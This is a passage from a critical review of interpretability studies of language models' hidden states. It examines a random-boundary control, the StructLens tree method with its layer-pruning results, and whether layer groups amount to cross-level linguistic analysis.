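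A last control compared the detected boundaries with random ones. The p-value was 1.00, the worst possible result, in all eight models. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the small number of trials, 20 per model, and concede that they have not confirmed that the boundaries matter causally. Too few trials would make a real difference hard to detect, but would not alone push every p-value to 1.00. The whole study took about 400 hours of computing time on data-centre graphics cards, so they or another group could feasibly repeat this control with more trials.

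### StructLens: trees drawn from hidden states

Sakajo and colleagues make a more modest claim. They look for units of different sizes inside each layer and do not name the units in advance. Their method links every token to the earlier token with the most similar hidden state, where similarity falls with distance:

similarity = 1 / (1 + ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖)

The links form a tree. Sakajo and colleagues then calculate what fraction of the tree's connected pieces cover an unbroken stretch of text. In "the canteen is closed", suppose "canteen" links to "the", and both "is" and "closed" link to "canteen". The tree has three connected pieces of three words. Two of them, "the canteen is" and "canteen is closed", are unbroken, but "the canteen … closed" skips "is", so the fraction is 2/3.

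In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, this ratio rises from the early layers to the middle ones and then falls. Shuffling the input lowers the ratio, so the pattern depends on natural word order. Checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B suggest that three-token pieces become common earlier in training than five-token pieces.

The method partly determines the order in which pieces appear during training. Every token links to an earlier one, so the first three tokens of any unbroken five-token piece also form an unbroken piece. Five-token pieces therefore cannot exist without three-token ones, and only the length of the delay between them is an empirical finding.

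Sakajo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare their pieces with linguistic phrases. They tested the trees by using them to choose which layers to delete from a model. With four of its 32 layers deleted, Llama 3.1 8B solved 57.1% of a set of mathematics problems under their best choice of layers and 43.0% under a standard choice. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the tree-based choices were no better on average, and Sakajo and colleagues describe the results as inconsistent.

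### Layer groups are not parts of a hidden state

None of the three frameworks divides one hidden state among levels, so none is a joint analysis in that sense. Information from early layers can persist in later ones, as inflection does, so "local" and "global" layers are successive stages of one vector, not separate parts of it. The additions made by the early, middle and late layers would count as parts, but a study would have to show that each group's additions carry mainly one kind of linguistic information.

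The interventions do not make the frameworks cross-level either. Adding noise to the late layers disturbs everything they represent, including grammar, so its effect on word choice cannot be attributed to discourse. *Multi-Scale Manifold Alignment* learns to predict the states of early layers from those of late layers. The model computes these states in the opposite order, so the mapping cannot show how information passes from one scale to the next.

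Both frameworks by Zhang and colleagues analyze groups of layers side by side, but the match between these groups and linguistic levels has not been proven. *StructLens* analyzes spans side by side, but these are three to five tokens long, so it does not cover discourse.
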